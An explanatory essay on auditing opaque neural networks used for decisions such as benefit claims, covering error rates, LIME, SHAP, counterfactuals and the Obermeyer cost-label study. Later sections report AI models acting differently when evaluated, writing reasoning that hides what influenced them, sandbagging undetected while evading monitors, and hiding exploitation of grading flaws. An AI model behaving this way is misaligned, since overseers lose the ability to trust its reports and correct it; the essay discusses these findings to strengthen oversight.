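# Monitoring the results of high-stakes automated decisions made by neural networks that cannot be inspected

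## What can and cannot be seen in an automated decision

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them, such as who receives a benefit, asylum, a loan, medical care or a job interview. Some of these systems apply rules that programmers wrote. Others use machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to records of past cases and then apply it to new ones. A neural network is one kind of machine-learning model. An organisation can see the network's inputs, its outputs and every number inside it, but nobody can read from those numbers why the output went against one claimant and not another.

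An *opaque model* is one that nobody can follow from input to output well enough to check, even with full access to it. The organisation that uses the model, the *deployer*, can still judge it by its results: how often its decisions turn out to be wrong, whom the errors affect, and whether either changes over time.

### One claim, from form to aftermath

In a hypothetical example, an agency decides 100,000 disability-benefit claims a year with a neural network bought from a supplier. A woman with a back injury sends in a form, a medical report and her work history. Staff turn these into a record, a row of numbers and codes, and some detail is lost. For example, her doctor's remark about good days and bad days may become a single code. The network converts the record into a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score counts against the claim. Her score is 0.71, and the system proposes refusal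 because it is above the agency's threshold of 0.60. A caseworker signs the proposal or overrides it, and the agency sends her a letter. Afterwards, she may appeal, apply again or give up, and her back may get worse or she may return to work.

The claimant knows what she sent and what decision she received, but not the record, the score, the threshold, or how long the caseworker spent on her file. A journalist or researcher sees less of her case but may see more of the system as a whole, if the agency publishes counts of claims, refusals and appeals. The agency can see every step it logs except how the network turns the record into a score. For that step it has the arithmetic but cannot check it as reasoning.

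The chain also doesn't include whether she was entitled to the benefit, and it wouldn't even if the network could be inspected. Her entitlement depends on her circumstances and the law, and the agency can only establish it by examining her case properly. Whether she was entitled is the *target* of the decision. The *label* is the recorded value that the agency uses as evidence of the target, and it can be wrong or missing.

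The threshold, by contrast, is fully visible. People chose it, and if they lower it, the agency will refuse more claimants, some of them wrongly. A fair amount of what matters in an automated decision also sits outside the network. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, describes responsibility as spread over organisational roles, infrastructure and decision points as well as code.

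### Why the weights do not yield reasons

A neural network is a long sequence of simple calculations. Each unit, or "neuron", multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function (one common choice replaces any negative total with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, so that the outputs move closer to the labels of past cases. No engineer picks the individual weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, notes that designers decide how a network learns but not what it learns.

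Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a logistic regression, which is simpler than a neural network, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The formula gives each factor its own coefficient, and Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that auditors can inspect these coefficients and understand which variables raise a score. In a neural network, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. A hospital stay may raise one claimant's score and lower another's, and the weights that produce this effect also help process the rest of the record.

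Looking at single neurons does not show how a network reached its decision. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that networks rarely use one neuron for one human concept. They compress many features into overlapping patterns of activity, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have tools that separate these features, but the paper warns that the tools can split one concept into several or merge related concepts into one.

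Better tools might still leave a gap. For the claimant, a reason links a fact about her to a condition in the law: the rule requires that she cannot walk a certain distance, and the evidence shows that she can. Training only brings outputs closer to labels, by whatever route works. So a perfect trace of the arithmetic might reveal that her score rose because of her postcode and a gap in her employment. That would be a true account of the cause, and it would be grounds for an appeal rather than a justification. (Methods that produce an explanation after the fact, and how far anyone can trust them, are a subject of their own.)

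### Secrecy, lack of expertise, complexity

Many systems are closed to outsiders without being opaque in this sense. In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell drew the standard distinction between three sources of opacity. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes them as deliberate concealment by a company or a state, the specialist skill needed to read code, and the mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

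The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) builds on this point. Its example of secrecy is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost argues that COMPAS is a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess, but trade-secret protection stops them. A court order or a statute could fix that. Where the problem is lack of expertise, the deployer can hire experts. Neither step helps much when a system is too complex even for experts, because the supplier could give every weight to the best engineers available and they still would not know the reasons for its decisions.

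The boundary is less clear than this scheme implies. Rystrøm and colleagues concede that thousands of interacting handwritten rules can also be too much for a person to hold in mind, and so can a regression with thousands of variables. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates systems that are opaque in practice, because of their size or their users' limits, from systems that are opaque in principle, which no user or developer can understand. It predicts that machine learning will often produce both kinds.

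The benefits agency has all of these problems. Its supplier keeps the design secret, its caseworkers cannot read code, and the supplier's own engineers cannot trace how the system turns a record into a score. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that the last problem should not excuse the first. They hold that commentators often overstate technical opacity, and that decision-makers can use trade secrecy, or the fear that applicants will game the system, as cover for serving their own interests. They propose starting with error rates and the distribution of errors and decisions across groups, which can be disclosed without revealing secrets. A suspicious pattern would then oblige the decision-maker to justify itself or disclose more. This seems right, but it requires someone to have measured the error rates, which is the hard part.

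### What an audit examines

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against a standard fixed beforehand. For automated decisions, the word "audit" refers to activities that examine quite different things.

An audit of the *process* examines how the organisation built and runs the system, including who approved it, what data went into it, what instructions the caseworkers have and what the logs contain. It does not require running the model. An audit of the model's *behaviour* runs the model on test cases and records the outputs, for instance to check whether changing one fact in an application changes the score. An audit of *results* compares decisions about real people with what was true of those people.

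A decision process that does well on one measure may do badly on another. An agency can have flawless paperwork and still refuse claimants it should have accepted. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of software for analysing DNA evidence, warns that a badly designed standard can lend credibility to audits that comply with it but don't achieve what the standard's creators wanted.

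Behavioural tests are useful only to the extent that the test cases resemble real ones, and testing the model alone leaves out the caseworker who signs the decision. For example, New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for business owners that ran on general-purpose language models, without enough testing on local rules, according to Rystrøm and colleagues. The chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rost also points out that some of the most advanced general-purpose models can detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently. A narrow network that scores benefit claims is unlikely to do this, but an agency that uses a general-purpose model for the same task cannot assume that it will behave in use as it did in testing.

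An audit of results does not require access to the inside of the system. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS in this way and found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged as high-risk. However, such an audit comes only after the decisions have affected people, and it requires a record of what defendants did afterwards to establish which flags were false.

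### Evidence from simpler systems

COMPAS is not a neural network, according to Rost, and neither are the systems in many of the best-documented public cases. Legal scholars have studied the failures of benefits platforms in Florida, Texas and California, which ran on handwritten rules. Rystrøm and colleagues report that these failures typically arose from wrongly coded rules or from software that distorted policy. By contrast, they class Amazon's abandoned CV-screening system as an opaque model. Amazon trained it on ten years of CVs, and it marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, but no one could trace this to a single rule. Readers often cannot tell which kind of system a paper describes. Of 91 influential papers on AI in government that the same researchers reviewed, 50 gave too little detail to determine this.

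The older cases remain useful because counting errors takes only the decisions and the truth about the people concerned, so the method is the same whatever produced the decisions. Even rules that people can read need this check. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule seems neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave. An auditor could study the rule for a long time without noticing this, but would notice it quickly from a list of the people excluded.

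A programmer can fix a rule-based system by finding and correcting the faulty line, but a neural network has no such line. The agency can retrain the network, change its threshold or add a separate check on its decisions, and must then measure the results again to learn whether the change worked.

### Two senses of "outcome"

The benefits agency grants 70,000 of its 100,000 claims and refuses 30,000. Group A makes 80,000 of the claims, and the agency refuses 22,400 of them, or 28 per cent. Group B makes 20,000, and the agency refuses 7,600, or 38 per cent. These figures are outcomes in the sense of a *pattern of decisions*, and anyone who has the decision records can calculate them.

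"Outcome" can also mean whether each decision was *right*, which counting decisions cannot show. The gap of ten percentage points might mean that the agency wrongly refuses many people in group B. It might equally mean that the agency is too lenient with group A, or that a larger share of group B's claims do not meet the legal conditions. Equal refusal rates would not show that the decisions were right either, because the agency could refuse the same share of each group but choose the wrong people in one of them.

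Cofone and Strandburg treat error patterns and the distribution of decisions across groups as separate signals. Common usage is looser. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties "outcome-level" accountability to aggregate outputs, which are a pattern, and gives New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software as an example. An organisation that claims to monitor its outcomes may therefore be monitoring only aggregate outputs.

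### The error table

To tell which decisions were right, the agency has to compare each one with the target. By convention, an *adverse decision*, one that goes against the person, counts as a "positive". A *false positive* is therefore a refusal of someone who was entitled, and a *false negative* is a grant to someone who was not. The agency checks the people it pays and has found that 3,500 of its grants were wrong. It does not keep checking the people it refuses, so the number of wrongful refusals is unknown and appears below as *x*.

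| | Claimant entitled | Claimant not entitled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused** | *x* (false positives) | 30,000 − *x* (true positives) | 30,000 |
| **Granted** | 66,500 (true negatives) | 3,500 (false negatives) | 70,000 |
| **Total** | 66,500 + *x* | 33,500 − *x* | 100,000 |

Every common error rate is a number of errors (one of the two error cells, or both added together) divided by a total. Most disputes about the error rate are about which total to use. The last column uses an illustrative value of 3,000 for *x*.

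| Rate | What it measures | Formula | If *x* were 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of entitled claimants whom the agency refuses | *x* / (66,500 + *x*) | 4.3% |
| False discovery rate | Share of refusals that are wrong | *x* / 30,000 | 10% |
| False negative rate | Share of claimants without entitlement who receive a grant | 3,500 / (33,500 − *x*) | 11.5% |
| False omission rate | Share of grants that are wrong | 3,500 / 70,000 | 5% |
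| Overall error rate | Share of all decisions that are wrong | (3,500 + *x*) / 100,000 | 6.5% |

The same 3,000 people produce a rate of either 4.3 per cent or 10 per cent. The supplier would probably quote the lower rate and a claimants' lawyer the higher one. Only the false omission rate does not depend on *x*, so it is the only figure in the table that the agency can report today, but it contains no information about anyone the agency refused.

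On the same volume of claims, the caseworkers whom the network replaced wrongly refused 3,000 people a year and wrongly granted 5,000 claims, making 8,000 errors in all. The network makes 1,500 fewer wrongful grants, but the agency's present records don't show whether it is an improvement overall, because that depends on *x*. If *x* is below 3,000, the network is better on both counts. If *x* is between 3,000 and 4,500, it makes fewer mistakes overall but turns away more people who were entitled to help, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to refuse a disabled person wrongly than to pay someone wrongly. If *x* is above 4,500, the network makes more mistakes than the caseworkers did.

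## What an explanation of a network's decision can show

The agency could ask its supplier to explain the network's refusals. The explanations might help the agency find out what drives the scores, but they would not reveal *x*, the number of wrongful refusals, because a refusal can be wrong even when its explanation is perfectly accurate.

Most of the available methods produce a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a decision that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. These methods answer different questions. For example, suppose a model far simpler than the agency's refuses a claim only if the record shows both a gap in employment and a recent change of address. It outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for a grant. A claimant has both features, and the model refuses her claim. Which feature was the reason for the refusal?

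### A simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The method is based on the idea that a network may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply on cases close to a given one.

LIME begins by rewriting the case as a list of components that a person can recognise, such as the presence or absence of particular words. It makes many variants of the case by switching components off at random, and it runs the model on each variant. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original case, and usually limits how many components the linear model may use. The coefficients of this stand-in are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

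L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where L measures how badly *g* reproduces the outputs of the real model *f*, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the network, but someone has to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and that choice can change the explanation even when the model stays the same. The two-feature model has only four possible records. If LIME weights all four equally, the best linear fit gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5. If it gives almost all the weight to the claimant's record and the two nearest it, both coefficients approach 1, because removing either feature would turn her refusal into a grant.

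*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) drew attention to the uncertainty that comes from LIME's random sampling of variants around a case, so two runs for the same claimant may not agree. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME can estimate how well its stand-in fits the variants, and an agency that buys such explanations should ask for that estimate too.

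### A score divided among the features

Another approach, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. SHAP shows how much each feature contributed to the difference between a person's score and a starting value, which Lundberg and Lee define as the model's average output.

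To calculate the contributions, imagine revealing the claimant's features one at a time and noting how much the expected score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on what is already known, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The contribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before *i*.

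Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the score among features has three properties: the contributions add up to the score, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before. LIME with its usual settings can violate the first or third property. SHAP owes much of its authority to this proof, but the proof applies only once someone has separately defined what it means for a feature to be missing.

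In the two-feature case, suppose that the point of comparison, or *baseline*, is a record with neither feature. If the employment gap is revealed first, the output stays at 0 and rises to 1 only when the change of address is revealed, so the change of address gets the credit. In the opposite order, the employment gap gets the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each feature contributes 0.5. Now suppose that the baseline record already has an employment gap. Revealing the claimant's own gap changes nothing in either order, so the gap contributes 0 and the change of address contributes 1. Both results are correct, but depending on the baseline, the claimant would read in her letter either that the two facts counted equally against her or that only her change of address mattered, without seeing which baseline had been chosen.

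This also happens with ordinary baselines. Suppose the software compares her with a whole population, either disability claimants, 80 per cent of whom have an employment gap, or working-age adults, 10 per cent of whom do. In both populations, one person in ten has recently moved, independently of employment. Compared with other claimants, her gap contributes 0.11 and her move 0.81. Compared with working-age adults, each contributes about 0.50. An agency could defend either population as the natural comparison.

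Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software approximates each feature's contribution, often by treating the features as independent of one another. It may then run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work history. If the software instead accounts for correlations, a feature that the model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Either way, the numbers don't describe causes in the world. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) notes that SHAP and LIME both represent the trained model and assume no causal structure.

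### The nearest record with a different result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. The woman with the back injury scored 0.71, and the agency's threshold is 0.60. Software would search for the record most similar to hers that scores below the threshold, and the explanation might be that the system would not have proposed refusal if she had two more years of recent work. Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change what they do to get a better one next time.

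Unlike the other methods, counterfactuals give explanations that anyone who can run the model can check by changing the record and looking at the score. But someone still has to choose which counterfactual to give. In the two-feature case, two counterfactuals are equally short, one without the employment gap and one without the change of address, so the agency must pick one or send both. A real record may have dozens, and which is nearest depends on whether two years of work count as a bigger change than one diagnosis code.

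A counterfactual may also be of no practical use to the person who receives it. The claimant cannot undo a gap in her employment. If moving house changed the outcome, moving back would not change how disabled she is. Knowing that the move affected the outcome might help her more in an appeal than as advice for her next claim.

| Method | Question it answers | Answer in the two-feature case |
|---|---|---|
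| LIME | How does the output change near this case, on a straight-line approximation? | The same coefficient for both features, anywhere from 0.5 to nearly 1, depending on the weighting |
| SHAP | How much did each feature add to the difference from a baseline? | 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1, depending on the baseline |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Remove either feature |

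### Tests of the methods

Nobody knows the network's true reason for a decision, so researchers cannot check an explanation against it. They have had to look for indirect signs that the explanation is wrong.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network, depend on what the network has learned. One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and another trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change drastically in both tests. Some methods passed, but others, such as guided backpropagation, produced much the same map even after the network's upper layers had been randomized. These maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which a person expects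 to see highlighted. Passing the tests shows only that an explanation depends on the network in some way.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared LIME, SHAP and other methods on the same predictions, checking which features each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether it counted them for or against the outcome. The methods often disagreed. The data scientists interviewed for the paper had met such disagreements in their own work, and most had no principled way to resolve them. The two-feature case suggests that the methods can disagree because each is right about a different question. A deployer therefore discloses rather little when it shows its regulator a list of top features without the method and baseline used to produce it.

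*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, a family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds when a feature changes a little. Suppose a score is 0.40 for someone who has never been out of work, rises to 0.80 at six months out of work, and falls back to 0.65 at twelve. A claimant who has been out of work for twelve months gets a contribution of +0.25 against a baseline of zero months. She would naturally conclude that more time out of work makes her case worse, but a thirteenth month would lower her score. The paper's remedy is for an auditor to decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model on inputs that answer that question.

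All of this assumes that everyone involved is honest. An organisation can also make its explanations look better than the system they describe.

### A language model's written reasoning

If the agency replaced its scoring network with a large language model, it could ask for reasons in plain English. Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation, this text can be part of the computation, because the model produces each word based on the words before it. The text might therefore be better evidence than a reconstruction by a separate tool, depending on its *faithfulness*, meaning whether it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

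Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the best-known study of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time in that study, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is faithful. In a further experiment, the Anthropic researchers used training that rewarded models for exploiting hints. The models exploited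 them more, but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, and a model's size did not predict how well it would do. Models mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 per cent of the time. The second figure is worrying for a benefits agency, since a file will often contain an earlier decision on the same person.

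These rates depend on how the test is run as well as on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly double the Anthropic figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his definition of acknowledgement was broader. When Young replaced the language model that marked the answers with keyword rules and a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and one model's rate rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. The test also counts every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint, though a few may have happened by chance.

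In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the hint was mentioned in 93 per cent of the reasoning passages and none of the final answers. The agency's letter to a claimant would presumably draw on the final answer, so it might leave out an influence that the agency has on record.

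Planted hints are artificial, but models' explanations can also be unfaithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that contradict each other, with a different argument each time. Models that write extended reasoning did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

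Newer models can be harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model's *monitorability*, roughly how well a monitor can detect misconduct from the written reasoning, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

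That need may grow. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that this alarmed several safety experts, mainly because they feared other companies would copy the design and extend it until people could not follow models' reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning monitorable.

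Something in the file may influence the model's decision, and the model may then write a fluent explanation about something else. A caseworker reading the explanation has no way to notice. For the agency, this is a much more ordinary worry than a model that schemes against its monitors, which is fairly remote.

### Reading the network's internal states

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity instead of what it writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by researchers at Anthropic in July 2026, describes a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. For each layer of a language model, the researchers calculate how a small change in internal activity would alter the words the model produces, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lens converts the activity at one moment into a ranked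 list of words that the model is disposed to use, whether or not it ever writes them.

The lists are often informative. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the list although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Changing the supposed cause and seeing the effect follow gives stronger evidence than a plausible written explanation. The lens also helped with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its own grading system and hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its lists even on prompts unrelated to those flaws, but never in a comparison model's lists. According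 to Anthropic, a researcher at Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

None of this lets anyone certify a single refusal. The agency's present network produces a score and has no vocabulary into which the lens could translate its activity. Even with a language model, the lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a word or fragment in the model's vocabulary. It lists these concepts without showing how they relate, so "employment", "gap" and "doubt" might all appear with no indication of whether the gap raised the doubt or settled it. Gurnee and colleagues also report that some lists make no sense to them, and they do not know whether these lists are noise or content they fail to recognise.

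The more serious gap is that much of the model's processing does not pass through the part that the lens reads. Anthropic estimates that this part accounts for less than a tenth of internal activity. In one experiment, its researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently used information about the language from two places, and the lens reached only one of them. The postcode may therefore have influenced the refusal of a claim even if "postcode" is absent from the lens's list. Sorting routine claims could well become a practised task that bypasses the lens, though nobody seems to have tested this. Anthropic does not claim that monitoring these representations is sufficient, and recommends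 the lens as one tool among several.

### Interpretable models or audited opaque ones

If explanations of opaque models are this unreliable, perhaps organisations should not use such models for serious decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the network in every case could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a person given one cannot tell whether their case is one of them.

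Rudin argues that for structured records with meaningful features, opaque models are often only slightly more accurate than interpretable ones, or no more accurate, although accuracy is the usual reason given for using them. Her main example is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. An interpretable model also lets people notice when an organisation has entered a fact about them wrongly, which a defendant facing a secret score cannot easily do. She proposes that no one should deploy an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs as well.

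Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, argue that forcing models to be simple is often the wrong policy. They analyze a game between a regulator and a lender that builds a credit model. The lender may have motives that the regulator doesn't share, such as an appetite for risk, and the regulator can only see a simplified description of the model. Requiring a model simple enough to inspect completely prevents the lender from distorting it, but also prevents the lender from fitting it closely to what the lender learns about borrowers. They show that simplicity does more harm than the distortion would, as long as the distortion is small compared with the uncertainty about the conditions in which the lender will use the model.

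Blattner and colleagues find that explanations designed to capture a model's average behaviour, as many standard tools aim to do, are generally an inefficient way for a regulator to audit it. Because she can see only part of how the model works, she does better to look for the errors she has reason to fear, such as excess false positives or racial disparities. If the lender can distort the model in only a few ways and the audit covers all of them, the audit can achieve as much as if the lender had shared her aims from the start.

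This is a theoretical result, and it depends on the regulator knowing which distortions to look for. The 2021 draft describes an empirical test on US credit-card data but omits the detailed findings, which the data provider was still reviewing. It also assumes that complex models predict better, which Rudin disputes for records like these. The agency could test part of this disagreement by fitting an interpretable model to the same past claims and comparing its errors with the network's. If the interpretable model did as well, the case for the network would be weak. But the comparison needs reliable labels for refused claims, which the agency doesn't have. Interpretability would not supply them either. Amsterdam built an explainable model for its welfare applications, and it still failed its pilot.

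Blattner and colleagues also argue that a regulator should generally not pass or fail a model on actual outcomes alone, because outcomes also depend on events the builder doesn't control. A lender that will fail its audit if defaults rise may protect itself against a recession by rejecting every risky applicant, including many who would have repaid. If a ministry punished the agency for any increase in wrongful grants, the agency would be safest refusing borderline claimants. This seems right as an argument about penalties, and it gives the ministry a reason to investigate the cause of a bad result before punishing anyone. But the ministry will hardly know there is something to investigate unless it has counted the errors.

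### Finding faults and choosing tests

Explanations have been more useful for raising suspicions about a model than for showing that it can be trusted. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. Its builders might reasonably have trusted it, because it was 94 per cent accurate on held-out posts from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to appear almost entirely in the atheism group. On web pages from elsewhere, its accuracy was 57.3 per cent. After the researchers removed many such features and trained a new version, accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent on the original collection but rose to 69 per cent on the web pages. People with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better classifier from the explanations,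 even though the worse one had the higher test score.

In another experiment, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, of whom 10 trusted it and 12 suspected that it was using the snow. After the students saw LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample was small, and the researchers had planted the flaw. The flaw was also easy to recognise, because people know that snow is not part of a wolf. A caseworker looking at a list of diagnosis codes may not know which ones should affect the decision.

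Some faults in benefit records would be just as easy to recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical data set in which patients' identification numbers correlated strongly with their diagnoses, an error that is hard to see in the raw data but obvious in a list of influential features. If explanations of the agency's refusals kept listing the office that scanned the form, someone should check whether that office's scanner drops pages. They could also run the same records through the network with only the office code changed, and have staff re-examine a sample of that office's refusals to see how many were wrong.

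## Choosing what to measure and what to record before launch

Staff who re-examine a refusal need to know what would make it wrong and to see the file as it stood on the day of the decision. The agency has to arrange both before it launches a network. After launch, it cannot recover a score that nobody saved or measure the work of caseworkers who have moved to other jobs.

### From target to label

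The target "whether she is entitled" is imprecise because two careful assessors could interpret it differently. One might judge the woman with the back injury on the papers she sent, while the other telephones her doctor. They might also differ on whether to consider her health when she applied or her health now. A usable target specifies the date and the evidence, as in "whether the claimant met the legal conditions on the day of the decision, as a full examination of her case would establish".

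No database contains that fact, so the supplier has to train the network on a substitute label, and the agency has to check the network against one. The easiest label to obtain is what caseworkers decided in the past. But the caseworkers made 8,000 errors in 100,000 claims, so a network that copied them perfectly would score 100 per cent in the supplier's tests and still get 8 per cent of claims wrong. Other labels have different faults. Appeal results cover only the people who appeal, and a return to work may show only that a refused claimant ran out of money. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list this kind of mismatch between a label and what it stands for among the recurring shortcomings of systems that make decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them.

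### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of sickness

The best-known example is from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, products of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

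The researchers obtained scores from a large academic hospital for its primary care patients under certain insurance contracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the patients, 6,079 had described themselves as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers used diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims to link each score to the patient's health and costs in the year the score was meant to predict.

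At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. Around the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, against 3.8 for White patients, and their diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia were worse too. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The bias came from the label, which was the patient's total medical cost. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons given in the paper include barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. Checking the scores against cost therefore revealed almost none of the large bias that appeared when they were checked against health.

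The most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The 46.5 per cent figure comes from a simulation, not a working algorithm. The simulation measured the size of the gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill.

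To test the effect of changing the label, they trained three new models the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model scored at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
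| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Using chronic conditions instead of total cost as the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group, even though the three labels might have seemed nearly interchangeable to someone who looked only at predictive performance.

Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, which sold the algorithm, called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use other data to select patients. At this hospital, doctors saw additional information about the patients, but it made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random from among those with similar scores, and chance could explain the difference.

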